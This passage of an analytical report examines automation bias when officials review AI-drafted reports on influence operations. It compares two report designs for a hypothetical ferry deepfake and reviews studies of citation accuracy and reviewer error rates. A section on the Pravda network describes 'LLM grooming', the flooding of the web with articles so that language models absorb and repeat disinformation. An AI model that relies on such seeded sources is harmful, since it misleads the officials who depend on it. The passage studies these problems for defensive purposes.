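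People also had trouble noticing errors. In one clip, a drone mistook an object on the ground for a person and began to track it. Crowd workers answered 23% of the questions about the state of that mission correctly, compared with 62.5% in a clip where a drone correctly identified mist. Five of the seven experts also believed that a person was there. Yet 87.5% of the crowd workers knew what the mistaken drone was doing, so they could follow the drone's behavior from the display but not the actual situation on the ground.

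Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made automation bias worse, but they inferred this, because nobody watched the missions without explanations. The two clips also differ in more than the drone's accuracy. Ten of the 15 complaints about objects being hard to recognise were about the clip with the imaginary person, and 81% of that clip's viewers looked at the video stream or wanted to. Many of them may have tried to check and been unable to see.

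The interface left out the detailed explanation when a drone's confidence was high, and in one clip this hid the details of a false mist report. A confidence threshold for showing evidence therefore has the same weakness as one for triggering review. The designers also put selected still images in the explanation box so that the operator wouldn't have to switch screens, but a few participants looked at those images instead of the live video. If the ferry report includes three frames that look artificial, the officer may never play the clip, so the report should link to the full clip and show who or what chose the frames.

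### Confidence scores and persuasive explanations

A confidence score alone may not help a person make better decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020), Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy asked people to predict, with a model's help, whether a person's income was above a set amount. Those who saw the model's confidence appropriately relied on the model more when its confidence was high. But their decisions were no more accurate, partly because they had little knowledge to add in the cases where the model was unsure. The duty officer is better placed if she has information that the system lacks. Otherwise, she learns from a score of 60% only that the system is unsure.

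Fact-checking is closer to her task. Chenglei Si and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (2023), asked 80 crowd workers to judge claims with different kinds of help. People were right about 59% of the time without help, about 73% with passages retrieved from Wikipedia, and about 74% with a language model's explanation. They took less than half as long with the explanation as with the passages.

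The averages don't show how much the model's wrong explanations misled readers. When the explanation was wrong, people who read it were right only about 35% of the time, which is worse than guessing. People who read the passages instead were right about 54% of the time on the same claims.

The researchers then had the model argue both that a claim was true and that it was false. People who saw both arguments were less likely to accept the model's wrong answers, but they did not do significantly better than people who saw only the passages. Adding the explanation to the passages did not clearly help either. For a ferry report, these results favour showing the log and the earliest posts over a paragraph that interprets them. They also give some support to including a field for contrary evidence. The participants were crowd workers judging general claims with a 2023 model. Newer models are wrong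 less often, but their explanations of wrong answers may be more persuasive.

### When an explanation helps

*In Search of Verifiability* (Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, 2023) argues that these results are mixed because an explanation improves decisions only if it lets the person verify the answer, and most explanations do not. Checking the answer must be easier than working it out alone, as it is with a completed sudoku.

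Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested a version of this idea with 731 people across five studies in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). Participants had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that sometimes chose the wrong one. In easy mazes, explanations made little difference because people could solve the maze themselves. In hard mazes, checking the AI's answer with a highlighted path was much easier than solving the maze, and people accepted fewer wrong answers. Explanations that took more effort to read helped less. People also checked more when a correct answer earned them more money.

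Low effort is not enough by itself. The check must also come out differently when the machine is wrong. Compare four things that a report could show about the ferry video:

| What the report shows | Effort to check | Would it expose a false claim of forgery? |
|---|---|---|
| "Irregular smoke texture in frame 212" | High for anyone but a specialist | Rarely, because the officer can't judge it |
| A fluent summary of the campaign | Low | No, since it would read just as well if it were wrong |
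| The captions of the first ten posts | Low | Only partly, because coordinated accounts can share a real video |
| The ship's log and the ferry operator's phone number | About five minutes | Yes, if the log is accurate or the operator knows what happened |

Reports on influence operations often explain the wrong things. The software produces plenty of detail about accounts and pixels, which the officer is poorly equipped to judge, but little about ships, ferries and ports, where one phone call could expose an error.

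### How a ranked list becomes a rubber stamp

Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019) argue in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* that letting the officer choose from a ranked list of responses, as many designers would, is a weaker safeguard than it seems. In their example, a large, slow aircraft approaches on what looks like a hostile course. It identifies itself as civilian, but the adversary is known to fake such signals, and the crew has little time. The system could declare the aircraft hostile, declare it friendly, offer ranked options or display the raw data.

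A ranked list can lead the user to approve the top option without judging it, even though it looks like the best way to keep a human in charge. At first the user studies the options. If the correct one is at the top often enough, the user starts to select the top option without reading the others, and time pressure speeds up this change.

Feldman and colleagues present no data, but simple arithmetic supports their argument. Suppose that the burden of a check is 1, the harm from a mistaken rebuttal is 100, and a check catches half of the mistakes. Leaving delay aside, checking is worthwhile only if the top option is wrong more than 2% of the time. The threshold is 20% for a removable label, where the harm from a mistake is 10, and 0.2% for an accusation, where it is 1,000. An officer can therefore sensibly stop checking labels from a system that is right 95% of the time. But after hundreds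 of labels, she may also skip the check on the one accusation, because it appears in the same list with the same button.

A ranked list can also narrow the decision before the officer sees it. If every option is a different wording of the rebuttal, she can choose one without considering whether the video is real. Percentages beside the options make this worse, because she may not know whether 94% is the chance that the video is forged, that the rebuttal will work, or that earlier officers would have chosen it.

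Feldman and colleagues propose that people the officer knows train the system for each deployment, so that she can trace a ranking to a particular mentor. She might then see that the advice reflects a colleague's decisions in last year's port strike, and judge whether the current situation is similar. That would be hard with a general language model, which did not learn from any single person. A simpler remedy is to list responses by consequence, without ranking them, and state the condition under which each is right. The officer then has to establish whether each condition holds. No experiment described here has tested that format, and officers might learn to skip the conditions as well.

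### The ferry video, reported twice

Both of the following reports describe the same evidence at 20:40 on the same evening. The first invites approval.

> URGENT: coordinated deepfake attack on allied navy
>
> The system has identified a hostile influence operation with 97% confidence. A deepfake video falsely shows an allied warship firing on a ferry. Fourteen visual and behavioural indicators support this finding. DISARM: T0087.001, T0084.001.
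>
> The video is spreading fast and could cause unrest in the port.
>
> Recommended: (1) publish full rebuttal, 94%; (2) publish short rebuttal, 4%; (3) monitor, 2%.
>
> Draft: "This video is an AI-generated fake. No allied ship has fired on any ferry."
>
> Press APPROVE to publish.

The second gives the officer the means to disagree.

> **Decision needed by 21:20:** Should the ministry publish the draft below? If nobody answers, it publishes nothing and the case goes to the deputy.  
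> **Main judgement:** The warship very likely (about 90%) did not fire on a ferry this evening.  
> **Weakest point:** This judgement rests on the allied navy's own log, and nobody has reached the ferry operator.  
> **Evidence:** The caption dates the attack to 17:30. According to the log, the ship was 60 nautical miles from the ferry route at that time [open log]. From 18:12, 46 accounts posted the clip within nine minutes, 41 of them with the same caption (DISARM T0084.001) [open posts] [play full clip]. The clip had 4,100 views at 20:30, 300 of them from the previous hour.  
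> **Other judgements:** The posting was almost certainly coordinated (97%). The clip is likely AI-generated (about 65%), but it may be old footage of an exercise.  
> **Evidence against:** Two of the 46 accounts are years old and seem to belong to local passengers.  
> **Unknown:** We do not know who made the clip or whether any ferry has reported gunfire.  
> **Fastest check:** A call to the ferry operator [number] would take about five minutes. If a ferry has reported gunfire, the draft should not be published.  
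> **Responses:** We recommend silence if views remain flat, the holding statement if the clip spreads before the operator answers, and the draft if the clip spreads and the operator reports no attack.  
> **Draft, cleared by the allied navy:** "The ship was not in the area at the time claimed in this video."  
> **Changed since 19:50:** The log arrived, and we raised the main judgement from likely to very likely.

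Both reports give the figure of 97%, which is the system's probability that the accounts coordinated their posts. In the first report, the figure also seems to cover the forgery, the hostile intent and the warship's innocence. The second report applies it only to the coordination and separates the other claims, so the officer can see that the system's estimate of whether a machine made the clip is fairly uncertain.

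That uncertainty is the reason for changing the draft and removing the deepfake code. If the clip turned out to show an old exercise, "AI-generated fake" would be false, and journalists who found the original footage could discredit the whole rebuttal. The statement about the ship's position would still be true.

The revised report replaces "spreading rapidly" with the number of views the clip gained in an hour. That number is only 300, which suggests the clip may be dying out, so the report now lists staying silent as the first option instead of the last. The headline also drops "urgent" and "attack", which the figure doesn't support. The reviewer can still see from the deadline how much time she has, without language that pushes her toward alarm.

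Three links and a telephone number have replaced the fourteen indicators. She can read the log in one minute, but she could not have evaluated the indicators in forty. The call to the operator is the most valuable item because its result could overturn the main judgement and does not come from the navy or the software. The old accounts matter less, since passengers may share a false video in good faith, but those accounts do give her a reason to open the posts.

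The second draft lacks the approval button that a real system would need. Designers could place it after the line about the ferry operator, with a field for what the operator said. This would add a few minutes to each approval, and the second draft already takes perhaps two minutes to read, compared with twenty seconds for the first. The extra time is small for one public rebuttal. But reading three hundred labels a night in this format would take ten hours, so the ministry would have to reserve the full format for statements in its own name.

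## How well can a machine write such a report?

Software can draft a readable situation report in minutes, and analysts who have tried these drafts mostly like them. But the citations often fail to support the sentences they follow, and the drafts commonly leave out facts the reader needs. Both faults are hard for a hurried reader to notice.

### SmartBook's reports from the news

Reddy, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *SMARTBOOK*, described a system that drafts situation reports from news articles. They tested it mainly on the war in Ukraine. SmartBook relied on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models, but it remains a clear example of how to build a report in steps:

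1. Software groups news summaries from a two-week period by the words they share. Each group becomes a chapter about one event. A small language model writes the chapter's headline, and the system searches Google News for that headline to find more articles.
2. GPT-4 reads the articles and proposes strategic questions, such as what motivated an attack. The system repeats this several times for variety, and another model removes the duplicates.
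3. A question-answering model searches the articles for answers to each question. The sentence that contains an answer becomes a claim.
4. Another model scores how well each passage answers the question, and the system keeps the best five.
5. GPT-4 summarises those five passages and cites them. The reader can click from the summary to the claim, the text around it and the article, and can see a rating of the outlet's political bias.

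SmartBook takes its questions from the articles, which limits what the report can cover. If no newspaper has asked where the warship was on the night of the alleged attack, the report may leave that question out.

Ten military intelligence analysts helped design SmartBook and then tried it. All ten agreed it would help analysts write situation reports, and eight considered its information accurate and reliable. The analysts checked its sources closely at first, then less as they came to trust it. Two members of Canadian government boards, who read such reports to make decisions, cared more about getting the information quickly than about where it came from. The duty officer also reads the report to make a decision, so she may not open the links to its sources either.

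An editing study gives better evidence of quality than these opinions. An expert analyst revised 94 summaries until they met professional standards, leaving 15% unchanged. Across the whole set, the analyst deleted only 2.3% of the text but added about half the original length in new text. More than half of the faulty summaries were incomplete, while 18.6% contained inaccurate information and 14.6% irrelevant information.

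The text may have been unreliable despite the small number of deletions. An automatic check found that the cited passages fully supported only 69.2% of the sentences. Many of the others may have been true but badly cited, or the expert may have missed some errors. One summary printed in the paper says that the dead in a missile attack on Dnipro included "a 15-year old girl, Kyrylo Tymoshenko". Tymoshenko was a senior official in the Ukrainian president's office, and the article had presumably quoted him on the death toll. A reader who didn't recognise his name would have had little reason to doubt the sentence.

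### Citations in newer systems

Deep research agents now do much of what SmartBook did. These are language models that search the web many times and then write a report with citations. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on whether each cited link opened, whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. The table shows six of the models.

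| Model | Link opens | Right topic | Supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A quick look at the links would therefore reassure the duty officer too easily. She would usually find a working page about the right ship, but the page might not contain the fact she needed.

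Citations became less reliable when the models searched more. When the researchers raised the limit on GPT-5.4's tool calls from two to 150, the share of its citations that supported the facts fell from 79% to 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 80% to 58%. For the ferry report, a system that reads the ship's log and the earliest posts may do better than one that collects everything written about the navy that evening.

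These percentages depend heavily on the test. Onweller and colleagues used a language model as the judge, and it marked any citation it was uncertain about as a failure. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On another benchmark it cites, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. A ministry would have to test its own system on its own kind of report.

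It should also use human judges for some of that test. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) compared systems that wrote English reports from news in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian. For the system with the best-supported sentences, an automatic judge accepted 93% of them, while mostly human judging accepted 64%. The human standard was strict, since every document cited for a sentence had to support all of it. A model also made about a third of the citation judgements in the mostly human assessment, after an error in assigning the work. Even so, the gap casts doubt on the organisers' view that citation accuracy is close to solved for systems with reasonable checks.

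*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces where the errors enter in three open-source systems. In these systems, some AI agents search, others take notes, and an "orchestrator" assembles the final report from what they pass along. The cited sources supported 58.7% of the claims that needed a citation in Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% in MS-Agent and 7.1% in TrajectoryKit. TrajectoryKit, which ran on a much smaller model, often attached an invented statistic to a real source.

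In AI-Q, 3.8% of the extracts copied from a single document had a fault, compared with 70.8% of the sampled sentences in notes that combined several documents. When the researchers gave the orchestrator the extracts instead of the notes, the share of supported claims rose from 64.5% to 69.7% on a larger set of questions. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information helped about as much. With either of these simple fixes, about 30% of claims still lacked adequate support.

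The ferry report can avoid some of this by quoting the relevant line of the ship's log. If one agent summarises the log and another summarises that summary, "60 nautical miles from the ferry route" could become "60 nautical miles from the port", and the link beside it would still work.

### What the reports leave out

A reader who opened every link in a report would still not discover the facts it left out. In the multilingual test, no system covered more than about 23% of the facts the assessors wanted, counting only facts with a valid citation.

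Zhang, Smucker and Clarke (2026), in *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems*, describe a task closer to the duty officer's. Systems wrote 250-word reports to help readers judge how far to trust a news article. Human assessors had researched 30 articles and listed the answers that a good report should give, such as who owned the outlet and whether a key statistic was correct. They then compared the reports with those lists:

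| How the report treated an expected answer | Share of judgements |
|---|---|
| Gave it in full | 5.0% |
| Gave part of it | 7.8% |
| Contradicted it | 0.8% |
| Left it out | 86.4% |

The task exaggerates the problem somewhat. The lists averaged 18 answers per article, a lot to fit into 250 words, and the systems could use only a fixed collection of web pages while the assessors could search the open web. But omissions outnumbered contradictions by more than a hundred to one, so a ministry that tests its reports only for false statements will miss most of their faults.

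Fixed fields expose such gaps, but only for facts that somebody thought to ask for in advance.

### Investigating a campaign with DISARM

Summarising the news would not tell the officer whether the accounts behind the ferry clip are fake. Tseng, Fernandez Toledano and colleagues (2026), in *An Agentic Operationalization of DISARM for FIMI Investigation on Social Media*, built a system that looks for such evidence in the posts themselves. It uses Claude Opus 4.5 and works in rounds:

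1. In the first round, the model only describes the data, including the number of accounts and the dates covered. It does not look for anything suspicious yet.
2. In each later round, it chooses a DISARM technique. It may try a new one or return to one that looked promising. An example is T0049, flooding the information space.
3. It forms a hypothesis. If someone is flooding a channel, comments should arrive in bursts, with some hours more than three standard deviations above the average.
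4. It writes and runs database queries, then scores the strength of the evidence from 0 to 10.
5. It splits the finding into at most three claims that someone could test separately.
6. Software turns each claim into a condition, finds every account that meets it and compares those accounts with labels showing which ones belonged to the operation.
7. Human experts review the claims that passed.

A claim passes only if it states a clear threshold, the result is statistically significant (p < 0.05) and the odds ratio is at least 3. The odds ratio compares accounts that meet the condition with accounts that do not:

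odds ratio = (operation accounts that meet it ÷ ordinary accounts that meet it) / (operation accounts that don't ÷ ordinary accounts that don't)

The researchers ran 15 rounds on each of two datasets. The first contained 595,814 comments posted by 30,297 accounts on Moldovan Telegram channels before the 2025 election. Human investigators had identified 584 of these accounts as bots. The second dataset covered a Chinese campaign on X against the exiled businessman Guo Wengui, with 617 accounts from the operation and 157 ordinary ones.

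| | Claims that passed | Techniques with at least one passing claim |
|---|---|---|
| Telegram | 16 of 42 (38.1%) | 9 of 14 |
| X | 8 of 42 (19.0%) | 5 of 14 |
| Both | 24 of 84 (28.6%) | 14 of 28 |

The first version of the paper, from January 2026, and the revision of 16 February give the same results. The 50% pass rate for techniques is the more favourable figure, because each technique had up to three chances to pass.

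The system did find things that people had missed. On Telegram, it surfaced more than 30 further accounts that behaved like bots. On X, it noticed that many accounts dated from August 2018, and 97% of those belonged to the operation. The 15 rounds took about 35 minutes of computing time and cost $11.40, which is much cheaper than a team of analysts. (The paper does not make clear whether this covers one dataset or both.)

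The system also missed synchronised posting in the X data, where some pairs of accounts repeatedly shared the same posts within about ten minutes of each other over several days. In the ferry case, the best evidence of coordination is that 46 accounts posted the clip within nine minutes. An investigator who relied on this system alone might have missed that evidence.

### A live incident has no labels

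The sixth step needs labels, which nobody has on the night of the ferry video. The researchers' labels came from X, which had already identified the Chinese accounts, and from analysts who had checked the Telegram bots by hand. A ministry could run the first five steps within the hour, but not the sixth, which rejected 60 of the 84 claims.

The reviewer would therefore receive all the claims, good and bad. If a live run produced 42 claims and they were no better than those in the study, between 26 and 34 of them would fail a test she cannot apply. Checking all 42 by hand would take three and a half hours at five minutes each. She would still have the model's own score for each finding, but the published results do not show whether high-scoring findings passed more often.

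A claim can be true and still fail the test if its threshold is vague or if it describes ordinary users almost as well as bots. For example, "Bots post duplicate comments" may be true, but people also post the same emoji repeatedly. The labels are also imperfect. The human investigators had overlooked more than 30 likely bots, so the test may have counted some correct detections as mistakes.

Passing the test doesn't prove much about an individual account either. Only about 2% of the Telegram accounts were known bots. A claim could pass with an odds ratio of exactly 3, and if its condition applied to few accounts, only about 6% of the accounts that met it would be bots. Such a claim is useful as a lead for an analyst, but a platform that suspended those accounts would mostly be silencing real users.

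Two datasets and one model are also a narrow basis for predicting how a current system would perform. Anthropic has released several models since Claude Opus 4.5, and a newer one might form better hypotheses or notice the synchronised posting. But a newer model isn't necessarily better, since Opus 4.6 did considerably worse than Opus 4.5 in the citation tests.

A ministry could partly make up for the missing test. An analyst might label a random sample of the accounts by hand to roughly check the most important claims. The software could also compare the accounts with ordinary users from the same port a month earlier, which would show whether the accounts' behaviour was unusual, but not whether anyone was directing it. Until someone does these checks, the report should mark the claims as untested.

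### When the operation supplies the sources

A report can cite a page accurately and still mislead the officer if the people behind the campaign wrote the page. Any system that reads the open web runs this risk. SmartBook took articles from Google News without assessing the outlets' credibility, which Reddy and colleagues list as a limitation.

The best-documented case is a group of pro-Russian websites that researchers call the Pravda network. France's VIGINUM described 193 of the sites in February 2024. They mostly copied material from Russian news agencies and pro-Russian social media accounts. In 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit organisation, estimated that the network produced at least 3.6 million articles a year. Because the sites were awkward for people to use, the organisation suggested that the articles were partly meant for the software that collects text for language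 models. It called this "LLM grooming". This purpose is an inference from the sites' design, and the network may also be meant to influence search engines.

Researchers disagree about how well such grooming works. NewsGuard, which rates news sites, asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims that the network had spread, sometimes using deliberately leading questions. It reported in March 2025 that the chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. Later that year, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots for the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* and found that only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites. The team concluded that the chatbots tended to use these sites when reliable outlets had published little on the subject, and that this lack of coverage explained the results better than successful grooming did.

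Even the more reassuring explanation is a problem for the ferry report, because reliable outlets may have published nothing about a forgery in the first hours after it appears. If the forger's allies have already posted fifty articles, a system that looks for the most relevant pages will find those. SmartBook kept five passages for each question, and all five could have come from copies of one Telegram post.

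Counting sources would make this worse. Reddy and colleagues propose giving each claim a verification score based partly on how many other sources support it, but a network of 193 sites can raise that score by repeating a claim across its sites. The software would have to trace the copies back to their origin and count them as one source.

Another defence is to filter sources by reputation. The system in *From Questions to Trust Reports* (Alwasiak, 2026) checks retrieved pages against a dataset of trustworthy and untrustworthy domains before it writes a report. Such a list can exclude known parts of the Pravda network, but it is less useful against newly registered sites. If the system excludes every unknown site, it may also exclude the port's local newspaper.

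An influence-response system has to read hostile sites because they are part of what it investigates, but it can restrict what they count as evidence for. An article on a Pravda site can show that the site repeated the ferry story at 18:40, but not that the warship fired. The report should rely on the ship's log and the ferry operator's account for that, because the forger can't change either by publishing more articles.

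## How often do people approve the machine's mistakes?

Even a well-designed report will sometimes label a real video a forgery, and the duty officer's review adds accuracy only if she catches enough of those errors. In the deferral rule described earlier, m was the share of false alarms that a reviewer approves, and there was no point in asking her once m passed 0.77. Comparable shares in experiments ranged from 8% to 69%, depending on the reviewers, the type of mistake and the counting method. None of the participants worked on influence operations, so each figure is an analogy from another task.

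### Moderators and readers of fact-checks

Content moderation is probably the closest of these tasks. Li, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Power Echoes*, asked 50 people to judge disputes between customers and businesses on Dianping, a Chinese review platform. Half worked alone, and half saw a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers made altered versions of 100 real disputes, most of which added one cue to one side's statement. The cue could be an appeal to the platform's rules, a threat, an offer of compensation, jargon or a web link with nothing behind it. Since the cue left the facts unchanged, the researchers treated any shift in the verdicts as bias.

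Five cues pushed the unaided group towards the merchant: rules, threats, compensation, jargon and extra length. Some helped the merchant even when the customer had used them. In the group with suggestions, threats, compensation, jargon and length had weaker effects, and the effect of jargon was no longer significant. But appeals to the rules helped the merchant more, with support 8.3 percentage points higher than in the unaided group. The empty links also swayed verdicts in this group, though they had made no significant difference in the unaided group. One participant trusted citations more "given the verification by AI", although no AI had verified them.

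A forger could exploit that assumption by pairing the ferry video with an invented naval notice and a dead link. The officer might think the software had opened the link, when it had only copied it into the report.

The experiment gives no value for m, because the researchers did not plant any wrong advice. They wrote the "AI" suggestions themselves, based on verdicts that Dianping's crowd of moderators had already reached. The participants were volunteers with an average age of 26, and several effects only just reached statistical significance.

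Fact-checking experiments come closer to measuring m. In the study by Chenglei Si and colleagues, people who read a language model's wrong explanations misjudged about 65% of the claims. People who read the source passages instead also made many mistakes, so the explanations seem to account for only about 19 percentage points of that error rate.

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2024), by Matthew DeVerna and colleagues, reports a larger trial in which more than 2,000 Americans judged political headlines. ChatGPT identified most of the false headlines but was unsure about many of the true ones. Readers believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly called them false, and believed false headlines more when it was unsure about them. On average, its verdicts did not help people tell true headlines from false ones.

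The second of those effects is a problem for situation reports, because an officer who reads that the software "could not determine" whether the ferry clip is authentic may take this as mild evidence that it is. Current models would mislabel fewer headlines than the 2023 version of ChatGPT did, but people might still respond to the remaining errors in the same way.

### Identifying aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a military task. Participants had a few seconds to decide, from the shape of the wings and tail, whether an aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or to an adversary. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

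People with very little background in AI changed their answer after receiving its advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among those with a moderate background and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. If that is right, giving a ministry's officers a one-hour introduction to AI might make them rely on it more. However, the researchers compared people who already had different backgrounds and did not train anyone.

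These rates include changes for the better as well as for the worse, so a lower rate is not necessarily better. Some evidence suggests that people with more AI background also chose better. Among participants who had done badly in the practice rounds, about half of the changes were improvements at low levels of AI background, and nearly 70% were at high levels. The average participant got only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, hardly better than chance, and someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice.

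Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3% of the time and the civilians 18.2%. (The paper also gives figures of 3.9% and 9.0%, which appear to be shares of all the AI's advice, right and wrong.) The estimates cover only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

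Both estimates probably understate m. A participant who had already misidentified the aircraft when the AI agreed with her did not switch her answer, so she is not counted as following bad advice. In the ferry case, an officer who already suspected a forgery and then read a report wrongly confirming it would still approve the mistaken rebuttal.

Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI may explain the cadets' advantage, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% correct in practice compared with 52% for the civilians. They had volunteered, and they took the survey in 2025, after two and a half years of public use of ChatGPT, whereas the civilians took it in 2022. Once the statistical model accounted for which group a person was in, neither practice scores nor AI background predicted who would follow bad advice. Something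 else about the cadets or the timing may have mattered.

The cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the researchers described the AI or analyst as extensively tested, and 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. The civilians barely distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' behavior as well-calibrated trust, which it would be if the descriptions were accurate. But in the experiment, advisers described as extensively tested were just as likely to be wrong as the others. An officer with the same habit could put too much trust in a vendor's claim that its forgery detector had passed extensive trials.

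The AI in these experiments gave wrong advice about half the time, far more often than any system a ministry would buy. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Reviewers may therefore approve a larger share of a reliable system's mistakes, even though it makes fewer of them.

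### From cockpits to company reports

Researchers first distinguished omission errors from commission errors in work on aircraft cockpits. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flight task. Some students had a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The computer was usually right, and the instruments were always right. When the computer failed to flag an event, the students who used it missed the event 41% of the time (an omission error), compared with 3% for students without the computer. When the computer recommended an action that the instruments contradicted, the students followed it about 65% of the time (a commission error).

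Because the comparison for omission errors includes people who had no automation, it suggests that the students with the computer had largely stopped watching the instruments. In the ferry case, an officer whose system monitors 200 channels may no longer read any of them herself, so if the detector misses a second version of the clip, she is likely to miss it too. The participants were students with no passengers aboard, and an airline pilot might have behaved differently.

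Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied a desk job. They asked 2,784 American crowd workers to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The table from the report appeared on the same screen, along with the rules for choosing the right number. How many mistakes got past the reviewers depended heavily on the kind of mistake:

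- They accepted 18% of figures with a wrong digit.
- They accepted about 23% of figures that came from the wrong cell of the table, such as the previous year's emissions.
- They accepted 69% of figures that were in the right place but broke one of the rules.

The same reviewers, looking at the same kind of screen, could thus have an m near either end of the range. In the ferry report, a mistyped time resembles the first kind of error, and a log entry from the wrong evening resembles the second. The third kind, which is the most likely to reach the public, would be a correct log entry that does not support the conclusion, for example because it records the ship's position two hours before the alleged attack.

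Every participant saw the AI's suggestions, so there is no way to tell how much of the 69% was deference. Some people may not have understood the rules and might have made the same mistakes without the AI.

Participants' attitudes to AI predicted their accuracy better than their age, sex or ethnicity did, though only 1,230 of them had taken the attitude survey a week earlier. People who viewed AI and automation favourably accepted more wrong figures. Sceptics caught more of them and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct ones. But four of the seven figures that counted towards the score were wrong, so habitual doubt improved accuracy. With a system that is right 95% of the time, the same habit could easily cause more errors than it prevents.

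*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a broader review by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, pooled 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to help when the people were more accurate than the AI and to hurt when the AI was more accurate. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions rather than creating something.

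If the software judges forged videos better than the duty officer does, and she has no outside information such as the ferry operator's account, her corrections will on average make the decisions worse, even if she pays close attention. The pooled experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks, so reviewers who rely on general knowledge are probably less useful now than the review suggests. A government may still want her approval for accountability, but it should not expect that approval to reduce mistakes.

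### Does the laboratory exaggerate?

Under the illustrative costs used for the deferral rule, the estimates lead to very different advice about when to ask a person.

| Reviewers and the machine's mistake | Share approved (m) | Asking is cheapest if the probability of a real campaign is |
|---|---|---|
| West Point cadets, wrong aircraft (Kahn and colleagues) | At least 8% | 0.19–0.89 |
| Young civilians, wrong aircraft (Kahn and colleagues) | At least 18% | 0.33–0.88 |
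| Crowd workers, wrong digit (Beck and colleagues) | 18% | 0.33–0.88 |
| Crowd workers, wrong explanation of a claim (Si and colleagues) | 65% | 0.63–0.76 |
| Students, wrong action in a simulated flight (Skitka and colleagues) | 65% | 0.63–0.76 |
| Crowd workers, broken rule (Beck and colleagues) | 69% | 0.64–0.73 |

If duty officers approve the machine's mistakes at the lower estimated rates, a ministry should consult them about most of the uncertain cases. If they do so at the higher rates, consulting them is worthwhile only for a narrow range of those cases, and the ministry would do better to spend the money on a more accurate detector.

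*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) gives a reason to prefer the lower estimates. It counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks that resembled their own work. Most of the nine used crowd workers, who had no stake in the result, or experts doing something unrelated to their jobs. Three of the nine tested experts on realistic tasks, and their evidence of bias was much weaker. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the automation bias in the literature comes from participants with no incentive to check the machine's output.

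The survey includes one study twice in its list of nine, and its breakdown of the nine adds up to ten. More importantly, the experts differed from the crowd workers in several ways, including their knowledge, their motivation and the difficulty of their tasks. The survey therefore cannot show that motivation made the difference. Studies with experts also tend to be small, and a small study can miss a moderate effect.

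Studies that directly tested whether motivation matters disagree. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a bonus for accuracy, and it made no meaningful difference, though the bonus was only 75 pence and went only to the top 10%. In the maze experiments by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, people did check the AI more when correct answers earned them more. The stakes in both studies were far lower than for someone who might wrongly deny a real attack in a government's name.

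Expertise can reduce the problem but does not remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. The task was close to their daily work, though no patient's treatment depended on their answers.

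The objection about crowd workers also applies less to some reviewers than to others. Ziadeh and Knoche point out that crowd workers want to finish quickly because they are paid per task. A platform moderator with a daily quota has similar incentives, so the results may describe him fairly well. The duty officer, who handles one consequential case in forty minutes, is more like the experts. An organisation that employs both should not assume that they approve the machine's mistakes at the same rate.

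### Whether experts find out that they were wrong

The experts in those studies had mostly learned their skills in jobs where people eventually find out about their mistakes. A radiologist, for example, may learn from a biopsy that she missed a tumour. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who came from rival schools of research on expert intuition, agreed in 2009 that people develop reliable judgement only where the environment is regular and they get adequate feedback on their decisions.

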